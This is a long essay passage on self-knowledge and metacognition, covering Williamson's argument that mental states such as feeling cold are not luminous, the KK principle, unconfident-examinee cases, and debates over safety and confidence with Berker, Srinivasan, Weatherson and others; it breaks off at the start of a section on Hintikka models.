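# Judging what one knows without transparent access to one's own mind

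## Knowing, believing, being confident, and knowing one's own mind

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one thinks, feels, wants and knows. Philosophers have often treated it as the most secure knowledge a person has. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that it is much less secure, and that a person can be in almost any state of mind, including knowing something, without being able to tell. Yet people judge what they know all the time, and often well enough to act on, as when a student decides she can skip a chapter or a doctor decides to ask a colleague. These judgments are part of what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. How good metacognition can be in a mind without a full view of itself is a question for both psychology and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Lately the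 question has also been applied to language models, since they too can state how confident they are.

### Two people who misjudge what they know

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a French Canadian, Jean, whom a man called Tom quizzes on English history. As Ambardekar recounts in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean insists that he knows no English history, hesitates, needs prompting, and feels fairly certain that his answers are wrong. He gets five of ten questions right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, 1603. When Tom tells him so, he supposes that he may have learned the answers in a course on Shakespeare. Philosophers call Jean, and the many later versions of him, the unconfident examinee.

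Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, describes a man with the opposite problem. N.N. is a generally well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that an assassin has just killed Abraham Lincoln in a theatre. He believes, with good reason, that Lincoln is President, and he takes this to be general knowledge. He is wrong and has no way of noticing his mistake.

To say exactly what has gone wrong with each man takes four notions that ordinary talk runs together: knowledge, belief, credence and evidential probability.

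Knowledge requires truth. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. When a team comes from far behind to win in the last seconds, spectators may say that they "knew" it would lose, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from this that knowing does not strictly imply truth. Most epistemologists treat such talk as exaggeration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). Truth alone is not enough for knowledge. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it even if tails comes up. Philosophers have never agreed on what else knowledge requires.

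Because knowledge requires truth, whether one knows depends partly on the world. While Lincoln lived, N.N. knew that Lincoln was President. When Lincoln died, N.N. no longer knew this, though nothing in N.N.'s head had changed. The standard conclusion is that knowing is only partly a state of mind, because it combines a belief, which is mental, with the truth of what one believes, which usually isn't. Williamson concludes instead that knowing is itself a state of mind, and therefore that some states of mind depend on what happens outside the person. On either account, N.N. could not have discovered by introspection that he no longer knew.

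Belief, in the sense that epistemologists tie to knowledge, is outright belief: being sure, or having settled the question. High confidence can fall short of it. A fan may make the home team favourites, and in a loose sense "believe" that they will win, while well aware that they may lose. Credence is the degree of confidence itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who holds one ticket among 10,000 in a fair lottery ought to have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, and may still decline to believe outright that it will. (Otherwise, why keep the ticket?)

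Evidential probability is how probable something is on a person's total evidence, whatever credence the person actually has. A gambler who knows that a die is fair but feels lucky may have a credence of one half that the next roll will be a six; the evidential probability is one in six. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, makes the notion exact. Take a prior probability distribution *P*, which fixes how probable things are before any evidence comes in, and let *E* be the person's total evidence. The evidential probability of a proposition *p* is then the probability of *p* given *E*:

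*P*(*p* | *E*) = *P*(*p* and *E*) / *P*(*E*)

Williamson identifies a person's total evidence, *E*, with everything the person knows. If one knows *p*, then *p* is part of *E* and has an evidential probability of 1. Jean's case is odd because, if he does know that Elizabeth died in 1603, the proposition has an evidential probability of 1 for him while his credence in it is low. Williamson adds that the story can be told so that, on Jean's evidence, it is extremely improbable that he ever had a lesson in the subject. N.N.'s case is more ordinary. He does not know that Lincoln is President, so the proposition is not part of his evidence, but his misleading evidence makes it highly probable, and he sensibly has a high credence in it.

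All this leaves open whether Jean knows. Radford thought he does, and *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) quotes his later slogan: "He remembers, so he knows." Five right answers in ten is a lot for a man guessing at dates. Ambardekar sets out a dilemma against this view. If Jean has good reason to doubt his answer, that reason undermines whatever evidence he had. If he has no good reason, his doubt is irrational, perhaps so deeply that we should hesitate to credit him with knowledge. Neither half of the dilemma seems decisive to me, and David Armstrong thought the example too unclear to test a theory with.

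[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Neither half of the dilemma is decisive, and the philosopher David Armstrong thought the example too unclear to test a theory with."]

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put a version of the case to passers-by on a Wisconsin campus. Their examinee, Kate, has memorised the date, panics when the teacher announces that one minute remains, and writes "1603", which feels to her like a guess. Of thirty people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said that she did, but only 37% of another thirty said that she believed it. With "think" in place of "believe", the latter figure rose to 77%, though Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that people took "think" to mean something like "guess".

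Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate knows the answer, but argue that she also believes it. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought one consciously endorses, from dispositional belief, information one has available in mind, such as the belief that 7 + 5 = 12, which people hold even while asleep. Kate's dispositional belief guides what she writes, but panic masks it, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when struck. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the surveys to bring out the dispositional sense, people's answers again fitted the orthodox view that knowing something entails believing it.

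Kate is an easier case than Jean, though, because she revised the date hours earlier and has every reason to think that she learnt it, whereas Jean recalls no lesson at all. One could therefore accept that Kate knows the date without accepting that Jean does. The reply is also harder to accept if one extends it to Jean, since he would then believe that Elizabeth died in 1603 while sincerely taking himself to be guessing, and so would have a belief that he cannot tell he has.

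### Luminosity and the KK principle

Williamson uses the terms "case" and "condition" to describe what one can and cannot tell. A case is a subject at a time in a possible world, which is one complete way things might be. A condition is something that obtains or fails to obtain in each case, such as sitting, feeling cold, or knowing that Elizabeth died in 1603.

One is in a position to know something if one can know it by attending to the question, without further evidence. A reader absorbed in a novel may be in a position to know that a clock is ticking in the room, although she has not noticed it. She is not in a position to know that the clock is four minutes slow, because she would need further evidence for that.

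A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it is always in a position to know that they are. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, gives sitting as an example of a condition that is not luminous. A blindfolded person who has taken a drug that dulls the sense of bodily position could be sitting without being in a position to know it. One such case is enough, because the definition covers every case. More promising candidates for luminosity include being in pain, feeling cold and having a desire, all of which Srinivasan (2013) lists in *Are We Luminous?*.

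The KK principle makes the same claim about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* gives its simplest form as the claim that whoever knows that *p* knows that they know it (K*p* → KK*p*). A more careful version requires only that the knower be in a position to know that they know. This version is the claim that knowledge is luminous.

N.N. is not a counterexample to the KK principle, because the principle concerns people who know, and he does not. His case refutes the claim that *failing* to know is luminous, since he fails to know that Lincoln is President and is in no position to find out that he fails to know it. Jean would be a counterexample if he knows, but whether people think he knows tends to depend on their theory of knowledge. Internalists hold that a true belief becomes knowledge through something the knower can find by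 reflection, so they can deny that Jean knows. Externalists allow that it may become knowledge through a fact Jean is unaware of, such as the reliability of his memory, so they do not have this reason to deny it. Williamson accepts that the example will not persuade a determined internalist, and his own argument against luminosity does not rest on it.

The claims about luminosity belong to a picture of the mind called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who wrote in 1641 that nothing can be in the mind, considered as a thinking thing, of which it is not aware. In the strongest version of this picture, people are both infallible about their own mental states, so that they never falsely believe they are in one, and omniscient, so that they are never in one without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* considers unqualified omniscience even less plausible than unqualified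 infallibility. Luminosity is weaker than omniscience, since it requires only that people could know they are in a state if they attended to it. H. A. Prichard, whom Williamson cites, extended the picture to knowledge itself, holding that one is always in a position to know whether one knows something or merely believes it. Srinivasan writes that if Williamson is right, the picture is an orthodoxy "from which philosophy must be cleansed". Merlo thinks that much of it could survive, because people's beliefs about their own minds might still be mostly right even if they are in some states without knowing it.

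### Three questions

It is easy to slide from "people cannot always tell what is going on in their minds" to "people are bad judges of what they know". Three questions need separate answers:

- Can one tell what state one is in?
- Can one tell whether one knows?
- Is one's confidence a good guide to truth?

Williamson counts knowing as a mental state, so for him the question about knowledge is a special case of the question about mental states. It still needs separate treatment, because a distant event can make a person lose knowledge. The question about confidence differs in kind from both because it concerns a pattern across many judgments, namely whether stated confidence matches how often one is right (calibration) and whether it distinguishes one's right answers from one's wrong ones (resolution).

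N.N. can tell that he believes Lincoln is President, but he cannot tell that he doesn't know it. His confidence may still be an excellent guide to truth. Suppose that among the hundred beliefs about public life that he holds most confidently, ninety-nine are true and only his belief that Lincoln is President is false.

Jean can report his doubts accurately, but if he felt equally unsure of all ten answers, his confidence gave him no way to pick out the five correct ones. He might then have left the whole page blank in an examination that deducted marks for errors.

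Williamson also gives an example of someone who is wrong about a simpler mental state than knowledge. A man thinks he does not care who wins a match, until his disappointment at the result reveals that he had been hoping for a different one. We can add to the example that he forecasts matches very well, so that teams he gives a 70% chance of winning do win seven times in ten. His confidence would then be a reliable guide to the results, even though he was wrong about what he hoped.

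Other people mostly care about the question of confidence. The Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within* (2025) observes that if someone says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, one may well ask why she thinks so, but asking how she knows that she thinks so would be close to pedantic. Listeners accept her authority over her own thoughts, but that is little help to a guest who is deciding whether to stop at the shop and needs to know whether there is beer. The guest cannot inspect her memory or reasons, and has only her "I'm certain" or "I think so" to go on. How far the guest can rely on those words depends on how often she is right when she uses them.

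A patient hearing a diagnosis and a programmer reading a language model's assurance that its code will run are both in the guest's position. Neither needs the speaker to have insight into its own states, as long as high confidence usually goes with truth and low confidence with error. Otherwise, the listener may act on a confident mistake like N.N.'s or discard a correct answer, as Jean would have done.

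## Williamson's argument that mental states are not luminous

If any condition is luminous, feeling cold should be, because people can tell whether they feel cold by attending to how they feel, and no thermometer or witness could settle the question better. Williamson therefore made it his test case, expecting an argument that works there to work almost everywhere. Williamson (1996) published an early version of the argument in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and philosophers still debate the fuller version in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

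### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold. She warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she attends only to whether she feels cold. At dawn she is sure that she does, but her confidence gradually fades, and by noon she is sure that she does not.

Divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. (If dawn is at six, *n* is 21.6 million.) The argument has four premises:

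1. At moment 0 she feels cold.
2. At moment *n* she does not feel cold.
3. If she feels cold at any moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
4. If she knows at any moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next moment.

The first two premises describe the morning. Premise 3 applies luminosity to it. Luminosity alone implies only that she is in a position to know that she feels cold, but she is attending as hard as she can, so she knows whatever she is in a position to know about how cold she feels. Premise 4 is the margin-for-error premise. A margin for error is how far the facts could shift, undetected by the knower, without making the known proposition false. Here the margin is the amount she warms in one millisecond.

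By premise 1, she feels cold at moment 0. By premise 3, she knows it, and so, by premise 4, she feels cold at moment 1. Premise 3 then implies that she knows at moment 1 that she feels cold, and premise 4 implies that she feels cold at moment 2. Repeating these two steps for each later moment leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 2.

At least one premise must be false, and Williamson rejects the third. He argues that at the last moment when she feels cold, she cannot know that she does, because by premise 4 she could know it only if she still felt cold a millisecond later. She may have known that she felt cold while shivering at dawn, but one moment when she feels cold and cannot know it is enough to refute luminosity.

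Berker's *Luminosity Regained* shows how to avoid the possible objection that nobody can make up her mind in a millisecond. The number of moments stays the same, but each lasts longer, and the person's feeling changes in small steps between them, so she always has a steady feeling to judge. The process then takes longer than a morning, but the logic is the same.

Williamson derives premise 4 from safety, the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Srinivasan illustrates this with someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a film of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed this even if the rain had just stopped. The woman at the end of her cold spell is supposed to be in a similar position. A moment later she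 would no longer feel cold, but she could hardly tell the difference, so her belief that she feels cold is right partly by luck.

### How far the argument extends

The same reasoning applies to conditions other than feeling cold, provided that a series of cases can lead from one where the condition holds to one where it does not, with changes too small to notice in between. An agonising pain can subside until it is gone. A computer on a desk can blur as someone's eyesight fails, until it no longer even appears to be there. Two words that a speaker uses as synonyms can drift apart in meaning, and evidence can dwindle until a rational belief becomes irrational. Berker, who sets out several of these cases, stresses the last because many philosophers hold that the demands of rationality, at least, must be accessible to the person subject to them. Williamson concludes that people are "cognitively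 homeless", meaning that they have guaranteed access to no substantial part of their mental lives.

The exceptions are conditions with no such boundary. A condition that never obtains is trivially luminous, since nobody is ever in it without knowing. One that obtains in every case, such as existing, may also be luminous. The argument also does not apply to conditions that always obtain if they ever do, though Srinivasan reports that Williamson sketches a different argument against their being luminous. Williamson regards any remaining luminous conditions as "curiosities".

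Even if an argument of this kind were sound, it would apply only to knowledge. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if anyone in it is in a position to believe *with justification* that they are. Justified beliefs can be false. For example, someone may justifiably believe that a book is on her desk at home when a burglar has just taken it. Justification therefore cannot require safety from error. So at the last moment when the woman feels cold, and for a few milliseconds afterward, she may be fully justified in believing that she feels cold.

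### Is it a sorites paradox?

The argument looks suspiciously like a sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something that is not a heap, yet taking enough grains leaves no sand. The paradox exploits the vagueness of a word like "heap", and nobody concludes from it that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher W. H. Wong has argued that premise 4 exploits vagueness in the same way. If she knows that she feels cold, then she does feel cold, and if she feels cold at one moment, she surely feels cold a millisecond later. Premise 4 follows from these two claims, but the second is a sorites premise and must be false at some point in the morning.

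Srinivasan answers that this is a bad way to derive premise 4 and not the one Williamson uses, since it doesn't mention safety. Williamson also proposes a test. If an argument depends on vagueness, making its terms precise should reveal the problem. Suppose, to adapt an example of Srinivasan's, that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of cold sensation. The sorites premise is now plainly false, because someone who drops from 100 units to 99.99 stops feeling cold. Premise 4 is as plausible as before, because someone with exactly 100 units can hardly tell her sensation from one of 99.99, so it is still doubtful that she knows she feels cold.

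This answers the simple charge, but Berker has a subtler one. He grants that knowledge requires some kind of safety and asks how premise 4 is meant to follow from it. On the ordinary understanding of safety, one knows something only if it is true in all similar cases in which one believes it. This allows it to be false in similar cases in which one does not believe it. I can know that a leaf is green even though it might easily have been brown, because if it had been brown I would not have believed that it was green.

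Now suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. Then she never believes it falsely that morning, and ordinary safety gives no reason to deny that she knew it for as long as she felt cold. To get premise 4, we must add that if she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it at the next. But that *is* a sorites premise, since it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

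Srinivasan accepts that the added premise is false and replaces it with a weaker one. Safety depends on what could easily have happened as well as what did, so it is enough that there is a *possible* case, very like the actual one, in which the woman feels exactly as she actually does just after she stops feeling cold, but still believes that she feels cold. Even if her belief in fact lapsed at the right instant, it did so by luck, which is not enough for knowledge.

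The reason to think there is such a case lies in how people form beliefs. Srinivasan takes it to be an empirical fact about creatures like us that if we believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in very similar situations. For example, someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and judges that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. A defender of luminosity who accepts ordinary safety must then hold that, one millisecond after the woman stops feeling cold, she has no disposition at all to believe that she feels cold.

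Berker had considered a premise of this sort and thought that it led to absurdity. Applying it repeatedly, each time to the case it has just produced, leads to a being who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun and yet believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan doesn't see this as a problem, because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one. This being would be nothing like the woman at her window, so the being's possible existence would not threaten what the woman knows. Srinivasan also doesn't find such a being so hard to imagine, since she might be the product of prolonged psychological priming, or of a philosophical theory that made her distrust every inclination to judge how she felt.

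### Which kind of safety?

The ordinary understanding of safety is not the only one, and how well the argument works depends on which one we choose. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, begins with a lucky guess in arithmetic. Mr Davis, who is bad at carrying hundreds, guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. He is right, but he does not know that the answer is 438, and a theory of safety should explain why. What Weatherson calls content-safety requires that *what he believes* be true in all similar situations. This cannot explain why Mr Davis lacks knowledge, since 193 plus 245 is 438 in every situation. Belief-safety requires that *his belief*, the particular state of his brain, be true in all similar situations. This explains the case better, because that state could easily have been the belief that the answer is 338. Weatherson thinks belief-safety is the better account of what knowledge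 needs.

The choice matters because only content-safety directly supports premise 4. Suppose that a single state of Mr Davis's brain is both his feeling cold and his belief that he feels cold, so the belief ends when the feeling does. At the last moment he feels cold, the content of his belief is about to become false, so content-safety fails. But he could never have held that belief falsely, because it cannot exist without the feeling that makes it true. Weatherson finds it plausible that such a belief is knowledge.

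Weatherson says it is an open empirical and philosophical question whether anyone's brain is like Mr Davis's. Mr Davis may also form a second belief about his feelings by a kind of inner observation, and Williamson's argument may well show that this belief is not knowledge at the boundary. Few states could be beliefs in their own existence. Feeling cold might be one, but knowing where to buy the best Guinness is surely not, and Weatherson thinks Williamson's argument succeeds for states of that sort. He therefore defends a much smaller range of luminous states than Descartes had in mind.

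Rohrbaugh and Neta (2004) raise a more general difficulty in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*. They argue that the safety requirement can be read in two ways, one obviously true but of no use to Williamson and the other false. To show that the second is false, they give an example that Bogardus (2012) retells in *Knowledge Under Threat*. A man drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass, and he would have falsely believed that the water was pure. Rohrbaugh and Neta judge that he knows the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong.

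Bogardus does not think the example works. He argues that the man was in danger of error shortly before he formed his belief, but that the danger had passed by the time he formed it because the lottery was over. Similarly, a driver who has narrowly avoided an accident at a closing level crossing is now safe. Berker, who opposes Williamson's argument, is also unconvinced by counterexamples of this type. Bogardus still rejects safety, but because of a different counterexample.

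He also points out that no such example could trouble Williamson, because Williamson does not define how similar two cases must be for error in one to rule out knowledge in the other. Williamson thinks that we have to judge this partly by asking whether the person knows. So anyone who judges that the man with the glass knows will also judge that the poisoned case is not similar enough to count. This protects safety from refutation, but it also makes safety less effective against someone who thinks that the woman knows to the very end that she feels cold, and who can reply that the next moment is not similar enough either. The philosopher Stewart Cohen has called the argument circular for this reason. Srinivasan accepts that it is circular but denies that it is viciously so, because the defender of luminosity would have to deny that two moments a millisecond apart on a slowly warming morning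 are similar. The two moments do seem similar in the temperature of the room, but it is less clear that they are similar in the woman's state of mind if one contains a feeling and a belief and the next contains neither.

Vagueness raises another difficulty for formulating safety. Between feeling cold and not feeling cold, there may be moments when it is neither true nor false that she feels cold, so a formulation has to specify whether a belief must be safe only from falsehood or from anything short of truth. Jonathan Vogel prefers to require safety only from falsehood. Srinivasan discusses his example of a baseball umpire who is right about every clear pitch but sometimes calls a "ball" when even the replay cannot settle it. Vogel thinks the umpire knows in all the clear cases, while Srinivasan thinks he does not know in the clear cases closest to the doubtful ones. She turns another of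 Vogel's examples against him, in which an urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Vogel agrees that a person who believes, before seeing it, that the chip just drawn is red does not know this, even if the chip is perfectly red. The only error the person risked was a belief that is neither true nor false, and that risk was enough to prevent knowledge.

### When believing is bound up with feeling

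Mr Davis is an extreme instance of a more general possibility that Berker raises. Perhaps someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she feels cold only if she does. Berker calls such a link constitutive, meaning that it belongs to the nature of the feeling and the belief and is not a coincidence between two separate things. If there is such a link, Srinivasan's case is impossible, because the woman in it has the feeling she will have a millisecond after the cold has gone and still believes that she feels cold. Premise 4 then does not follow from ordinary safety.

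Berker objects that Williamson's argument works only if there is no such link, and that assuming this begs the question, because people who believe in luminosity usually believe in a link of this kind. He does not try to prove that the link exists. To illustrate the objection, he describes a person who judges by feel whether the air outside is below a certain temperature. If her belief lapsed at the exact instant the air reached that temperature, everyone would put it down to chance, since her sense of temperature is inexact. The same would be true of judgments about one's own feelings if introspection worked like eyesight, with similar defects, but few of the philosophers Williamson is attacking think it does.

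Berker argues for taking the link seriously by citing a thought experiment of Ernest Sosa's, in which a man's beliefs are wildly at odds with his experience. The man believes that he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that he is looking at a lump of coal when his experience is of a snowball. Berker thinks that no such man is possible, and concludes that there must be *some* necessary connection between what people feel and what they believe they feel. He admits that this falls well short of what he needs, because one can agree that nobody could be wrong about everything they feel and still think that anyone could be slightly wrong.

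Srinivasan adds that philosophers often adopt constitutive theories of self-knowledge *because* those theories make the mind luminous. A theory adopted for that reason cannot serve as evidence of luminosity. Her main reply does not depend on this point, and it grants the link Berker proposes.

### From belief to confidence

Williamson's official defence of premise 4 concerns degrees of confidence. He uses "confidence" to mean the degree to which a person relies on a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do, which is different from her credence in it. For instance, a lottery player with one ticket among 10,000 has high credence that it will lose, but she may not rely at all on the premise that it will lose, only on the premise that it will *very probably* lose.

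Srinivasan defends a version on which knowledge requires what she calls confidence-safety. If one knows, with a certain degree of confidence, that one is in some condition, then one is in that condition in every sufficiently similar case in which one's confidence is the same or slightly lower. This rules out misplaced confidence in similar cases, even when the confidence is too weak to amount to belief.

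Suppose that it takes 80% confidence to believe something outright, and that the woman believes that she feels cold exactly when she does, as Berker's link requires. At the last moment of cold, her confidence is 80%. A millisecond later it is just below 80%, and she neither feels cold nor believes that she does. She has never held a false belief. But she is now almost 80% confident of something untrue, so by confidence-safety she did not know a millisecond earlier that she felt cold, and premise 4 holds. The derivation needs only one other assumption, that someone with a given confidence in one situation is disposed to have a similar confidence in very similar ones. Berker himself calls a stronger claim about the woman's confidence indisputable.

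Berker rejects confidence-safety instead. He supposes that we could measure feelings of cold in units he calls freezons, and that the woman's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion, and it drops below the threshold for belief just as she stops feeling cold. Her beliefs seem to Berker as reliable as beliefs could be, but confidence-safety implies that at some moment she is too unreliable to know.

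Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction of it that is full, and he believes that it is at least half full exactly when it is. Henry fits Berker's description, but he judges the glasses poorly. When a glass is only a fifth full, and anyone can see that it is not half full, he is still 20% confident that it is. When it is four-fifths full, he is only 80% confident. Confidence that varies with the facts in this way is therefore not maximally reliable.

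That removes Berker's example but does not yet show that confidence-safety is true, so Srinivasan describes a better judge. Henrietta watches glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, climbs steeply to 80% (her threshold for belief) at exactly that point, and soon reaches 100%. Srinivasan thinks Henrietta does not know, at the halfway point, that the glass is half empty. An instant earlier she was 79% confident of the same thing when it was false, and if she had faced several decisions that depended on it, she would probably have acted on a falsehood in some of them.

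Her other example is Mirra, who sees two rows of what look like barns. The front row is real, and she is 70% confident that it is a row of barns, which is just enough for belief. The row behind is fake, and she is 69% confident that it is a row of barns. Srinivasan finds it "somewhat odd" to say that Mirra knows the front row to be barns. I agree, but part of the oddness may come from Mirra's low confidence that they are barns. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires more than 70% confidence can agree that Mirra doesn't know this without accepting confidence-safety.

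Berker also objects by comparing minds with ordinary machines. No real lamp built to turn red above a certain room temperature changes colour instantaneously, but we would still call a good one reliable. If knowledge required a sudden drop in confidence at the boundary, we would be holding minds to a standard that no device could meet. Srinivasan answers that confidence-safety leaves people a great deal of knowledge. Even Henry knows that a glass is half full once it is full enough, though he lacks this knowledge at the boundary. Berker asks whether the lamp, or the woman, is reliable enough over the whole period, whereas Srinivasan asks whether each belief is reliable at the moment it is held. Everyday talk about reliable instruments fits Berker's measure better. The examples that make safety attractive, such as the filmed rain, favour Srinivasan's, since a person with generally excellent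 eyesight can still fail to know on one occasion.

Srinivasan's version of the argument relies on confidence-safety, which does not follow from ordinary safety, as Cohen showed and she accepts. Its support therefore has to come from examples like Henrietta and Mirra. Her version also makes luminosity depend on the kind of creature involved. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% at the halfway point, the glass's being half empty would be luminous *for her*, and a being whose confidence about its own feelings behaved in this way could have a luminous mind. Srinivasan welcomes this result because she wants to know whether *our* minds are luminous. Finally, her argument does not work against philosophers who think that knowing one's own feelings is not a cognitive achievement and so need not meet the usual standards of reliability. They can keep luminosity, but only by treating self-knowledge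 as very different from other knowledge.

### An argument without safety

In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman (2020) think both sides have misunderstood ideal confidence. They define a person's confidence in a proposition as the objective chance, across nearby situations, that she relies on it. An ideally reliable person would rely on it in exactly the nearby situations where it is true. Her confidence that she feels cold would therefore equal the proportion of nearby situations where she feels cold.

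Let coldness run from 0 to 1, let a person feel cold when it exceeds a cutoff *c*, and count as nearby every situation in which her coldness differs from its actual value *i* by less than *d*. If all these situations are equally likely, then close to the cutoff her ideal confidence that she feels cold is

(*i* + *d* − *c*) / 2*d*

If the cutoff is 0.6 and the distance is 0.2, a person with a coldness of 0.62 feels cold, but her ideal confidence that she does is only 0.22 / 0.4, or 0.55. Goldstein and Waxman assume that knowledge requires confidence above some threshold and, for simplicity, set the threshold equal to the cutoff, at 0.6. She therefore doesn't know that she feels cold until her coldness passes 0.64. Luminosity fails between 0.6 and 0.64, and the argument doesn't use a safety premise.

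Confidence-safety also fails. At a coldness of 0.65, the same person knows that she feels cold, with a confidence of 0.625. At 0.59 she does not feel cold, and her confidence is 0.475, which counts as similar in Goldstein and Waxman's model. So they agree with Berker in rejecting Srinivasan's premise, but they accept Srinivasan's conclusion.

The argument now depends on their definition of confidence. In nearby situations, their ideal person relies on feeling cold exactly when she does feel cold. She never acts on a falsehood, yet near the cutoff she counts as too unsure to know. Some readers have raised a similar worry with them about God, who would be less than fully confident of any truth that could easily have been false. They reply that, given what they mean by "confident", there is no particular reason to expect God to be maximally confident. Anyone who finds that reply strange has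 a reason to doubt that knowledge requires confidence in their sense.

### Knowing what one believes and how sure one is

Williamson's argument should also apply to belief and confidence, which people report when they say how sure they are, because these fade gradually, as warmth and pain do. Suppose a juror's confidence that the defendant is guilty falls gradually from 95% to 30% over a long trial, and consider the condition of being at least 80% confident of guilt. If that condition were luminous, the juror would know she was in it until she left it, and the four premises would lead to the same contradiction as before.

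The juror is left only slightly ignorant of her own credence. If she cannot detect shifts of less than 0.05 in it, then at 0.82 she is not in a position to know that it is at least 0.8, but the argument does not rule out her knowing that it is at least 0.75. She can report her confidence roughly, but she cannot always know which side of a threshold it is on.

A paper published in *Episteme* in December 2025 argues that even this does not apply to belief. It distinguishes two of Williamson's arguments. One is specifically about knowledge and concerns a man judging the height of a distant tree. If we assume that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it, then together with some plausible premises it follows that he knows the tree is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood, so the assumption or one of the premises must be false. If "knows"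 is replaced with "believes" throughout, the conclusion is that he *believes* the tree is not 666 inches tall. He is mistaken, but there is no contradiction, so this argument does not carry over to belief.

The form of the cold-morning argument carries over to people's beliefs about their own beliefs. One asks whether the woman knows that she *believes* that she feels cold, as that belief fades, instead of whether she knows that she feels cold. Here the *Episteme* paper revives Berker's strategy and applies it to beliefs about beliefs. Many philosophers think that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On this view, when I ask myself whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky and not into my mind. Others think that a belief and the belief that one has it are partly the same state. On either view, people's beliefs about their beliefs would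 be tied more tightly to those beliefs than their beliefs about feeling cold are to feeling cold. The tie could take two forms.

In the first, a person is completely confident that she believes something whenever her confidence in it reaches a certain threshold, and otherwise has no confidence that she believes it. Her confidence about her own belief then jumps at the threshold, as Henrietta's would have to for the glass to be luminous for her, and Srinivasan's derivation fails. The paper's example is recognising somebody who is walking towards you. For a while you have no idea who it is, and then you suddenly realise. This describes recognition fairly well, but the juror's case is different. As her confidence in the defendant's guilt slips from just above the threshold to just below it, she would have to go from being certain that she believes the defendant is guilty to having no confidence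 that she does. It is hard to see why a mind that changes gradually in every other respect should do this.

In the second form, a person's confidence that she believes something always equals her confidence in the thing itself. The paper compares her to a device that displays the reading of a thermometer in a warming liquid. The device is never wrong about the reading, so it would be perverse to call it unreliable just because the reading is always about to change. But the comparison leaves out the feature that matters for confidence-safety. The device replaces the old figure as soon as the reading changes, whereas this person can stay highly confident that she believes something after she has stopped believing it. If belief takes 80% confidence and she is 79% confident that it will rain, she is also 79% confident that she believes it will rain, when she does not. She is in the same position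 as Henry, except that her confidence is about her own belief rather than the glass.

As evidence that people fit one pattern or the other, the paper cites experiments in which confidence goes with accuracy in simple visual tasks. It acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. In fact it is very indirect, because people in those experiments judge whether they were right, and someone can be good at that without knowing perfectly what she believes. The paper does establish that the cold-morning argument cannot settle whether belief is luminous until we know how people come to know their beliefs. It rightly concludes only that an obstacle to luminous belief has been removed, not that belief has been shown to be luminous.

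### The premises still in dispute

The dispute is over premise 4. Everyone agrees that the woman feels cold at dawn and not at noon, and Berker's longer moments deal with the step from being in a position to know to knowing. Those who derive premise 4 from ordinary safety must deny that feeling cold and believing that one does are linked as Berker suggests, while those who derive it from confidence-safety can accept the link but must persuade people that nearly believing a falsehood is enough to destroy knowledge of a truth. Both derivations need the neighbouring moments to count as similar. Ramachandran examined four strategies for defending the argument and concluded that none succeeds.

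Even if premise 4 is false, luminosity could still be false. Goldstein and Waxman reject luminosity on other grounds, and *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument about cold but separately refutes the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. Defenders of luminosity also have a much stronger case for feelings, and perhaps beliefs, than for knowledge. A feeling might be a belief in its own existence, but knowing that Elizabeth died in 1603 is not a belief that one knows it. Weatherson, who did as much as anyone to defend luminosity for feelings, gives it up for knowledge.

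## Knowing without knowing that one knows

If knowledge is not luminous, someone can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. Williamson argues that this gap can be enormous, much larger than the juror's uncertainty about which side of a threshold her confidence is on. In what he calls improbable knowing, someone knows a thing even though her own evidence makes it almost certain that she does not know it. Internalists would not accept Jean, the unconfident examinee, as an example, so Williamson argues from the limits of eyesight, using a kind of model that the logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962.

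### Three worlds in a row

In Hintikka's models, knowing something means ruling out the possibilities in which it is false. Each model has a set of possible worlds and a relation that links each world to the worlds where everything one knows in the first is true. One knows a proposition in a world if it is true in all the worlds which that world is linked to. Since nobody knows anything false, every world is linked to itself.

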